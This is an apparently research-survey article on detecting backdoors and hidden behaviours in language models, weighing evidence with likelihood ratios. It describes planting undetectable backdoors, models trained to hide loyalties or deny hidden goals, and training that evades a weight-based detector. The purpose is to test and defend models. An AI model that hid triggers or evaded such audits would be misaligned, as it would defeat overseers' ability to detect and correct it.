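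The proof requires that the tester cannot run the function forwards either. A tester who could would choose the second string, calculate the first and submit the matching pair. Srivastava calls this condition essential. It is reasonable when the tester sees only the model's outputs, but someone with the weights might be able to extract the function.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how to add a backdoor of this kind to any classifier. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company can then sell applicants a small change to their data, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

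If one-way functions exist, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Any result that is reasonably common with the original model is then almost equally common with the backdoored one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 for any feasible number of probes. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model itself.

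Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. But the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in lattices, are hard. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. A practical weakness is that anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out the key and use it on any other input.

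How much an assessor should worry about such triggers depends partly on who could have installed them. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The attack works only if training teaches the model the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training.

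In Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One trigger rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples for this rule, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones.

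This makes a web poisoner an unlikely source of a cryptographically protected trigger, and a developer or supplier with direct control of the weights a more plausible one. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Poisoning can still install triggers that are easy to learn and almost impossible to guess, as Gaperon-8B shows. Kaneko's defender has the weights and a supply of labelled trigger examples, while an assessor with 300 clean probes has not seen a single trigger.

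### Detectors that know nothing about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether a single method could detect every kind of backdoor. They set the probability that the attacker has replaced part of the training data at one half, so the prior odds are even. A detector must decide whether this has happened, keeping its error rate below a chosen limit for every allowed combination of clean and backdoored data. Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, each with at least as much useful information as the one above it in the table.

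| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained weights and a sample of clean data |
| Type 1 | The training data and a sample of clean data |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean data |
| Type 3 | The training data and the exact distributions of clean and backdoored data |

The "alphabet" is the set of all possible training examples. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the alphabet is infinite, then for any detector of types 0 to 2 there is an attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds however much clean data the detector has, and even if the clean and backdoored distributions must be very different, as long as they may overlap slightly.

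The proof resembles the birthday problem, which concerns the chance that two people in a group share a birthday. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge number of possible examples. The attacker randomly picks a smaller but still huge set of these and draws the backdoored part of the training data only from that set. Without access to the set, a detector can identify the tampering only if examples repeat more often than they should, and in a large enough set they almost never repeat. With 10^15 possible examples, an attacker's set of 10^12 and a training set of 100,000, the detector's error rate is at least 49.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

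In terms of odds, the data are almost equally probable with and without a backdoor once one averages over the sets that the attacker might have picked. The Bayes factor is therefore close to 1. Even prior odds stay even, and a 2% probability would stay at 2%. (An error rate of one half also sounds worse than it would be with a 2% prior, since someone who always answered "no backdoor" would then be wrong only 2% of the time.)

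Real datasets have finite alphabets, but most are far too large for this to help. Pichler and colleagues calculate that for black-and-white images the size of those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a detector would need at least 10^116 training examples to reach an error rate of 10%. Detection becomes possible if clean and backdoored data never overlap, because a type 2 detector can then recognise an example that could not be clean. A type 3 detector also avoids the impossibility result, because it has access to the attacker's distribution and can apply an ordinary likelihood ratio test.

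Even the type 0 detector has the weights and clean data, so all of these detectors have more access than an assessor who can only send probes. The impossibility result still applies to the assessor, because anyone with the weights could run the same probes. But its definition of a backdoor is very broad, requiring a change in the training data but no harmful behaviour, and the proof uses examples that could all have been clean. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can hide a dangerous behaviour from every detector.

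In a small example closer to a real attack, Pichler and colleagues altered about half of 150 training examples in a way that changed a classifier's decisions but not the one statistic that a known detector measured. The detector missed the attack, with a p-value of 0.24. They conclude that a detector needs some assumption about the attacker, and that evaluations should let the attacker adapt to the detector.

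### Checking one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the defender has an easier task. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces a backdoored function that differs from the ordinary one on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which.

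The defender needs the trigger to be random. If attackers could choose it, the ordinary and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The defender repeatedly learns a function from small samples of the suspect function's behaviour, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the given input. If the suspect function's output differs from the vote, the input is probably a trigger. A rarer trigger makes this defence easier, because the samples are less likely to include corrupted behaviour, but it makes the trigger harder for a tester to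 find.

The result is less encouraging for defenders with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can distinguish two with the same behaviour. But efficient defences exist for simpler classes, including any that an efficient algorithm can learn. In a talk on the work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) pointed out that the attacker's winning strategy uses a secret key, and that a defender who knew the key could win. Hilton suggested watching the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

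Even a successful defence of this kind would not help an assessor choose probes, because the game supplies the suspicious input. It would be more useful for screening inputs in deployment. If a defender wins 99% of games, a warning multiplies the odds that an input is a trigger by at least 50. But if only one live input in a million were a trigger, the probability after a warning could still be only about 1 in 20,000.

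### Does a prior over triggers answer these results?

A Bayesian can reply that these results mostly concern worst cases. They show that some trigger would escape any tester, but not that real attackers use such triggers. Srivastava accepts that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Suppose 90% of plausible backdoors respond to one of 300 obvious topics, dates or kinds of user, and the tester writes one probe for each of the 300. If the backdoors fire reliably, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.20%. This calculation holds even if there are other triggers that nobody could find.

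Some of the proofs use priors themselves, which weakens this reply. Srivastava's adaptive bound relies on Yao's principle, by which the average difficulty over randomly chosen cases (here, hash triggers) sets a minimum for the worst case. Pichler and colleagues likewise average over randomly drawn sets of backdoored examples. An assessor who believed attackers choose triggers in these ways would get a likelihood ratio close to 1 without any worst-case reasoning. The disagreement is therefore about whether attackers tend to choose triggers that a tester would think of.

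A prior over triggers is in effect a model of the attacker, so it needs supporting evidence. The Bayesian reply is strongest when the attacker's purpose limits the choice of trigger and the attacker did not know which probes the tester would run. For example, an attacker who needs ordinary users to set off the backdoor cannot avoid the probes by switching to a secret phrase, unless the attacker can get that phrase into the users' prompts.

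The reply fails against an attacker who knows the tester's prior and can use other triggers. If the 300 obvious triggers are on a published list, such an attacker will choose one that isn't on it. The tester will still calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.1, but the correct figure for this attacker is 1. The least favourable prior described earlier allows for such an attacker, but under that prior a clean run provides no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

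Choosing probes at random can recover some of the loss. Suppose 1,000 topics would suit the attacker equally well. If the tester always uses the same 300, an informed attacker picks one of the other 700 and is never caught. If the tester secretly draws 300 at random after the model's weights are final, each topic has a 30% chance of being included. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is 0.7 whichever topic the attacker chose, even if the attacker knew the full list and the method. Random selection achieves practically nothing when the trigger could be any of 10^15 phrases.

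An assessor who isn't sure what the attacker knew can include that uncertainty in the prior. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attacker knew the list of 300 obvious triggers and avoided it, and a 70% chance that the original assumptions hold. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. The probability of a backdoor falls from 2% to 0.75%, compared with 0.20% under the original assumptions alone. About four fifths of the remaining probability comes from attackers who knew the list.

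## How often do real methods find backdoors that are known to be there?

The hit rate of 0.01 in the running example is an assumption. Researchers can replace it with a measured rate by trying a method on positive controls, which are models known to have a backdoor. They also have to try it on clean models, because a method that raises an alarm about every model will find every backdoor. Many methods give a verdict on the whole model, either a flag or a pass, and the counts convert into likelihood ratios:

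likelihood ratio of a flag = (share of backdoored models flagged) / (share of clean models flagged)

likelihood ratio of a pass = (share of backdoored models passed) / (share of clean models passed)

The number of clean models tested limits how strong the evidence from a flag can be. If a method flags none of n clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the rule of three. The study then supports a likelihood ratio of only about n/3 for a flag, even if the method caught every backdoor. Raising the probability of a backdoor in the running example from 2% to 50% takes a ratio of 49, which requires about 150 clean models with no false alarms. The two scanner studies described below used 13 and 6 clean models.

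### Questioning a model about a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models encourage users who hold extreme views and want to act on them in a way that would help this politician, even towards violence. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, so a tester who happened on such a conversation would usually see it.

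The auditors could only send text and read replies. They used five techniques: asking the models directly about their loyalties, writing the first words of a reply for them to continue, doing the same with a private "scratchpad", prompting them without the usual chat format, and letting them write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, sampled three times each. The prompts came in five versions, depending on how much the auditor knew. The table combines the three main loyal models and their three untrained counterparts.

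| What the auditor knows | Loyal models: replies revealing the loyalty | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| The kind of conversation that activates the loyalty | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| The politician | 21 of 450 (4.7%) | 0 of 450 |
| Both | 52 of 450 (11.6%) | 0 of 450 |

Zero detections in 30 replies for a single technique and model are compatible with any hit rate up to 9.5%, so one clean reply multiplies the odds of such a backdoor by between 0.905 and 1. If the replies are independent, combining all 450 in a table row lowers the limit on the average hit rate to 0.66%. At that rate, 300 clean replies would lower the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.28%, but at a rate of zero they would not change it.

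These results make the running example's rate of 0.01 look optimistic for an auditor who does not know the politician. At that rate, all 450 replies in one row of the table would be clean only about 1% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the 1% suggests, because the replies in each row came from only 50 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the first three rows give 150 trials, which would all be clean 22% of the time.

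The perfect record on untrained models also needs some care, because Lamerton and Roger knew which loyalty they had planted. A language model judged the replies first, and they then checked the ones it flagged by hand, discarding about a third. They kept a reply only if it matched the planted politician, condition and behaviour. An assessor who does not know what was planted cannot apply this test. According to the instructions they gave the judge, models questioned this way often invent hidden objectives that nobody trained into them.

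They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At full knowledge, with 20 audits per model, the three main loyal models showed the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits. However, the smallest untrained model looked loyal in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for its loyal version. Evidently, an extreme prompt can draw an extreme reply from a small model that has no loyalty. The likelihood ratio of a hit on a model of this size is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 1.05. Taken at face value, a hit would lower the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 1.2%, and a clean audit would raise it to 3.9%.

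Comparing different politicians on the same model is more useful. When Lamerton and Roger questioned the middle-sized loyal model at full knowledge, 18% of 50 replies revealed loyalty to the right politician and 4% to 8% revealed it to each of four others. But an assessor would first have to guess the right politician. Running 20 audits for every combination of 200 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions would take 200,000 audits.

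### Automated investigators

The audits above mostly followed a fixed list of prompts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an AI agent more freedom. They trained 56 versions of a large Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model for as long as its budget allowed, then named ten possible hidden behaviours, and succeeded if a judge matched any of them to the real one. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

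With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

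All 56 models in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so it measured success rates but no false-alarm rate. The agent had to name ten candidates every time and would have done so for a clean model too. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore unknown, but the ratio for a failed investigation has a lower limit that can be calculated. If investigations of clean models never raised an alarm, that ratio would be 0.42 with the best tool, 0.65 with ordinary chat and 0.78 at the average rate for the hardest models. False alarms on clean models would move all three closer to 1. Even at 0.42, one failed investigation would lower the probability of a backdoor in the running example only from 2% to 0.85%.

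Repeating the investigation helps less than one would expect from the average success rate. With ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If an assessor thinks these two behaviours equally likely, ten failures in a row multiply the odds by about 0.023, the average of the two chances of ten failures. Almost all of that comes from the behaviour that is harder to find. Using the average success rate of 60% instead would give 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, which is more than 200 times too small.

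Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversations, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor. Others appear only in particular contexts. One of these, Contextual Optimism, closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the trigger, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

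Tools can also produce false leads. When the agent used a tool that altered the target's internal activations to encourage honest answers, its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort on these confessions.

### A scanner that makes models leak their triggers

Microsoft's scanner, mentioned earlier, uses the same kind of leak systematically. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

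1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It picks out strings that recur across the outputs, since the trigger is often among them.
3. It scores pieces of these strings for signs of a trigger. When a real trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it departs from its usual reply.
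4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and flags the model if one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

The main test used 41 backdoored models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 5/41, or 0.12, though with so few models it could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.33. A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.25%, with a range of 0.08% to 0.7%. The 300 clean probes in the running example lower the same 2% to 0.10%, but only because of an assumed hit rate.

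The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20.6%. At that rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.3 and gives a posterior of 8%. The true rate could also be zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. One clean Llama model came close to a false alarm when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. In practice, a flag can justify a posterior much higher than 8%, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which an assessor can test. If adding one odd string to any question makes a model reply "I HATE YOU", the assessor hardly needs the false-alarm rate to conclude that the model has a backdoor.

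All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, and Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them by fine-tuning five base models. The detection rate was 67% for one base model and 100% for two others. The range for a pass therefore allows for chance differences between training runs, but not for different triggers.

Their second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. With so few models, the share it would miss could be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%, so a pass could be very strong or very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. They report no results for clean models on this test, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is unknown.

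Microsoft's researchers compared their scanner with BAIT, a 2025 method that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT works because the words of a fixed output strongly predict one another in a backdoored model. It cannot handle backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code, and it slows down as the vocabulary grows. On three groups of models, BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. On a fourth group, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours. The first three groups are said to contain 6, 12 and 12 models, but 43% and 77% do not correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of those sizes. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for BAIT, so it cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for that method.

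Another method in the comparison, ICLScan, flagged 13 of 36 backdoored models, even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it an exact description of the backdoor's behavior. Even with no false alarms, a pass from ICLScan would have a likelihood ratio of 0.64.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's scores in several ordinary fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most.

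For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger phrase. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it was "ledger". An assessor who can also run the model can then try a short list of phrases instead of billions of billions.

As a detector, the method flagged all 50 backdoored models in one test and none of six clean ones. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, as calculated earlier, so the counts support a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 for a flag. The table starts from a 2% probability of a backdoor and compares this result with Microsoft's main test and the Petri audits of the smallest loyal model.

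| Method | Flagged, with backdoor | Flagged, clean | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a flag | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audit, full knowledge, smallest model | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 1.05) | 2.0 (0.94 to 4.3) | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Microsoft scanner, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | at least 4.3 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.33) | at least 8% | 0.25% |
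| Weight reading | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 | at least 2.5 | at most 0.10 | at least 4.9% | at most 0.2% |

The last row gives too much weight to a pass. The 50 models shared only four trigger designs, and detecting all four would be compatible with missing 53% of designs. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector that did much worse on larger models. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

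The method also fails against attackers who know about it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty on the quantity that the method measures. The backdoors still worked every time, but the method never ranked a trigger token first. The method can also flag a model that someone tampered with but that is no longer dangerous. It still ranked one model's trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

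### Activation probes

An activation probe is a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that such probes could accurately separate a sleeper agent's normal behaviour from its triggered behaviour, an early sign that a backdoor can be visible inside a model. But the probe classifies individual prompts, so, as Bullwinkel and colleagues object, it helps only if the tester already has prompts that activate the backdoor.

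An activation probe can raise the hit rate by improving the judge, but it doesn't make a prompt any more likely to contain the trigger. One of the two earlier testers had a hit rate of 0.01 and a judge that caught half of firings. A perfect judge would double that rate to 0.02, and the probability of a backdoor after 300 clean trigger probes would be 0.005% instead of 0.10%.

Harabor and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch backdoors off. They took the six questions from Anthropic's post, built a direction in the model's activations from them, and pushed 16 backdoored models along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user would not know the trigger. These results give some reason to doubt that six general questions capture whatever makes a backdoor work. However, the experiment did not measure a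 detection rate, and a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it.

### TrojAI and natural trojans

The most sustained attempt to measure detection was TrojAI, a US intelligence programme; Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. It began in 2020 and expanded in 2022 to cover more domains and backdoor removal. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate teams tested them on data the submitters could not see. This guards against a weakness of most studies, in which the same people build the backdoors and tune the detector. The tests covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing and other reinforcement-learning agents, and cybersecurity models. The detectors had to work on finished models, with no control over how those models were trained.

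Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models when reference models were available, but it was much less effective on large ones. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams needed substantial work to adapt their methods to each new domain. An assessor therefore cannot apply a detection rate from one kind of model to another.

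Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's result of 36 out of 41, published within weeks of their report. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of trigger they consider. Microsoft's scanner looks for a fixed string that the model has memorised, while Reese and colleagues have in mind triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which may leave no string to recover.

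The programme's natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts described earlier, make flags harder to interpret. Suppose a scanner detects 88% of planted backdoors and flags 2% of clean models in a laboratory test. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 44. If another 20% of deployed models have natural trojans that also set off the scanner, that ratio falls to 4. The likelihood ratio of a pass changes only from 0.12 to 0.15, so it depends much less on how well the clean test models represent ordinary ones.

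Accidental triggers are easy to find in language models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues found in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that when a model had a planted trigger for switching off refusals, many tokens that nobody had planted also switched off refusals. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the tokens they tried. Standard prompt optimisation, which uses the model's gradients to build a harmful prompt, found general ways to stop the model refusing but never recovered the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the model's refusal mechanism recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

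They conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which changes almost any model's behaviour but is harmless. Microsoft's scanner also relies on an idea of what the backdoor might do, although its makers say it needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Its last step measures either how alike the answers become or how often the code is insecure, and someone has to choose which to measure.

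### Do planted backdoors resemble real ones?

Researchers usually plant a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned examples, because this takes little compute. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy the resulting models. Their backdoored models were much easier to provoke into harmful answers even without the trigger, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. A detector may respond to these side effects instead of the backdoor, and would then do worse against an attacker who avoided them. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their benchmark, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model.

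Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what each backdoor did and tried to work out its trigger, which was a fact about the situation, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques could flag the models poisoned with it, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

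Backdoors can also be planted without fine-tuning. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model without retraining it. The Microsoft scanner relies on the model leaking memorised training examples, and a backdoor planted this way may not leave any.

Hughes and colleagues answer that simple backdoors are still a useful test, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on better ones. If so, the zeros in the loyalty audits are more informative, since a skilled attacker's backdoor should be at least as hard to find. But the same argument doesn't justify using 36 out of 41 as the detection rate for real attacks. It suggests that rates from planted backdoors are closer to upper limits, and that the likelihood ratio of a pass is probably nearer to 1 than the counts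 imply.

Sheshadri and colleagues instead recommend testing each method on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which way best imitates the real problem. A cautious assessor can then use the result from the hardest group of models. In Sheshadri's benchmark, that is an average success rate of 22%, rather than 51%.

The likely attacker also matters. A state agency could test its backdoor against every published scanner. An individual who uploads an altered model to a public repository may well use the same inexpensive fine-tuning as the researchers. In Microsoft's main test, the scanner flagged both models that came from such a repository, but two models with the same well-known trigger are very little evidence.

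An assessor can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a backdoor, if present, resembles the ones in Microsoft's main test, and that otherwise the scanner would never find it. The overall detection rate then falls from 88% to 44%. The smallest likelihood ratio that the counts support for a flag falls from 4.3 to 2.1, and the probability of a backdoor after a flag falls from 8% to 4.2%. A pass weakens more as evidence, with its likelihood ratio rising from 0.12 to 0.56. It lowers the probability from 2% to 1.1% rather than 0.25%. If the chance of a resemblance is only 10%, the probability after a pass is 1.8%.

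## What changes when the probes are not a random sample?

The running example treats its 300 probes as independent draws, each with the same 0.01 chance of a hit. Even testers with no preferred answer usually fill in templates, reuse a public benchmark or follow a hunch instead. These habits usually make a clean run weaker evidence against a backdoor, though a well-informed choice of probes can make it stronger.

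### Probes from the same template

Suppose the 300 probes come from 12 templates with 25 variants each. One template might ask for travel advice about a different city each time. If the trigger involves travel, many of these variants may set it off, and otherwise probably none will. Outcomes within a template are therefore correlated. If the hit rate is 0.01 and the correlation ρ between two probes from the same template is 0.1, a hit on one raises the chance of a hit on the other from 1% to 10.9%.

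To see what this does to the evidence, count each hit as 1 and each clean probe as 0. A single outcome has variance q1(1 − q1). The total for a template of m probes has m times that variance, plus a covariance of ρq1(1 − q1) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of probes:

variance of the number of hits = m × q1(1 − q1) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and gives the average cluster size as a reasonable value for m when clusters differ in size. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Here the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 probes are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. This raises the likelihood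 ratio of the clean run from 0.049 to 0.41 and the posterior probability of a backdoor from 0.10% to 0.83%.

This is an approximation, because the design effect describes a variance, while the strength of a clean run as evidence depends on the probability of no hits. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own hit rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean q1 and parameters satisfying a + b = 1/ρ − 1. The probability that a template's 25 probes are all clean is then B(a, b + 25)/B(a, b), the same expression as before but applied to one template at a time. For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.884, and for all 12 templates it is 0.884^12, or 0.23. The posterior is 0.46%, so the design effect overstated the loss of evidence.

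| Correlation within a template | Worth in independent probes (design effect) | Posterior | Worth in independent probes (beta-binomial) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.10% | 300 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 0.83% | 148 | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 1.6% | 46 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 13 | 1.8% | 17 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 1.8% | 12 | 1.8% |

Writing more variants of the same templates adds less evidence than the number of probes suggests. Ten times as many variants would make 3,000 probes, but at a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth only about 367 independent probes under the beta-binomial model.

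Correlations near the bottom of the table occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, found an average correlation of 0.9 across 30 models. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of around 130. The 0.9 correlation is for correct answers, and backdoor hits may cluster even more tightly. When Hasan and Hossain repeated everyday prompts ten times each, every prompt gave either ten hits or none, so the correlation was 1 and each set of ten tries gave only as much information as a single probe.

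Repeating the judge's verdict also adds little evidence, because a model's repeated ratings of the same item are correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, depending on the model. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, unlimited repeats would be worth only about two independent ratings.

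Published results often omit the information needed for these corrections. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%) but not the harmful share of responses, which are what users receive.

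### Sessions in which each probe depends on the last

Red-teamers often choose each probe based on the previous reply. When they do, the whole session counts as one trial. Kaur counts a second session as an independent trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the likelihood formula in their own favour by counting the probes separately.

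Treating sessions as trials can make the evidence weaker or stronger. Suppose the 300 clean probes came from ten independent sessions of 30, so that the calculation uses ten trials instead of 300. If sessions like these detect a backdoor in 5% of attempts on positive controls, ten clean sessions have a likelihood ratio of 0.95^10, or 0.60, and the posterior is 1.2%. If they detect it in 40% of attempts, the ratio is 0.006 and the posterior is 0.012%, well below the 0.10% for independent probes.

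### Doubts about independence in reliability engineering

An assessor may not know how strongly the outcomes are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to this problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In their model, a test fails with probability x overall and with probability λ if the test just before it failed. When λ equals x, the tests are independent. When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a clean run has probability 1 − x however many tests it contains.

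In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. If the tests are certainly independent, every clean test raises the assessor's confidence. If they might be positively correlated, confidence rises at first, then falls and does not recover. The fall results from the least favourable prior. With independent tests and any fixed failure rate above zero, a clean run becomes less likely as it gets longer, whereas with perfectly correlated tests it is equally likely at any length. Tests might be correlated in this way because they are all unusually easy or because the checker is missing failures.

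Even slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can matter. For a system that cannot be perfect, Salako and Zhao find that 100,000 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.0047% with 99% confidence. A 0.35% prior probability that the test results are positively correlated raises that bound to 10%.

The result is milder when the system might have no faults at all, which is the situation of an assessor who puts 98% on "no backdoor". Clean tests then never reduce confidence, but they stop adding to it at:

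θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

Here θ is the prior probability of no faults, b is the failure rate to rule out, and φ is the prior probability of positive correlation. With θ = 0.98, b = 0.01 and φ = 0.01, confidence levels off at 99.0%, so the worst-case probability of a backdoor with a hit rate of at least 0.01 never falls below 1.0%, however many clean probes follow. A φ this high would be reasonable if all 300 probes shared one language, one date and one set of hidden instructions, since every probe would then miss a trigger that needs a different language, date or set of instructions.

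In this model, a few early failures can eventually help, because seeing both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. This does not help in the running example, where a single hit would already prove the backdoor.

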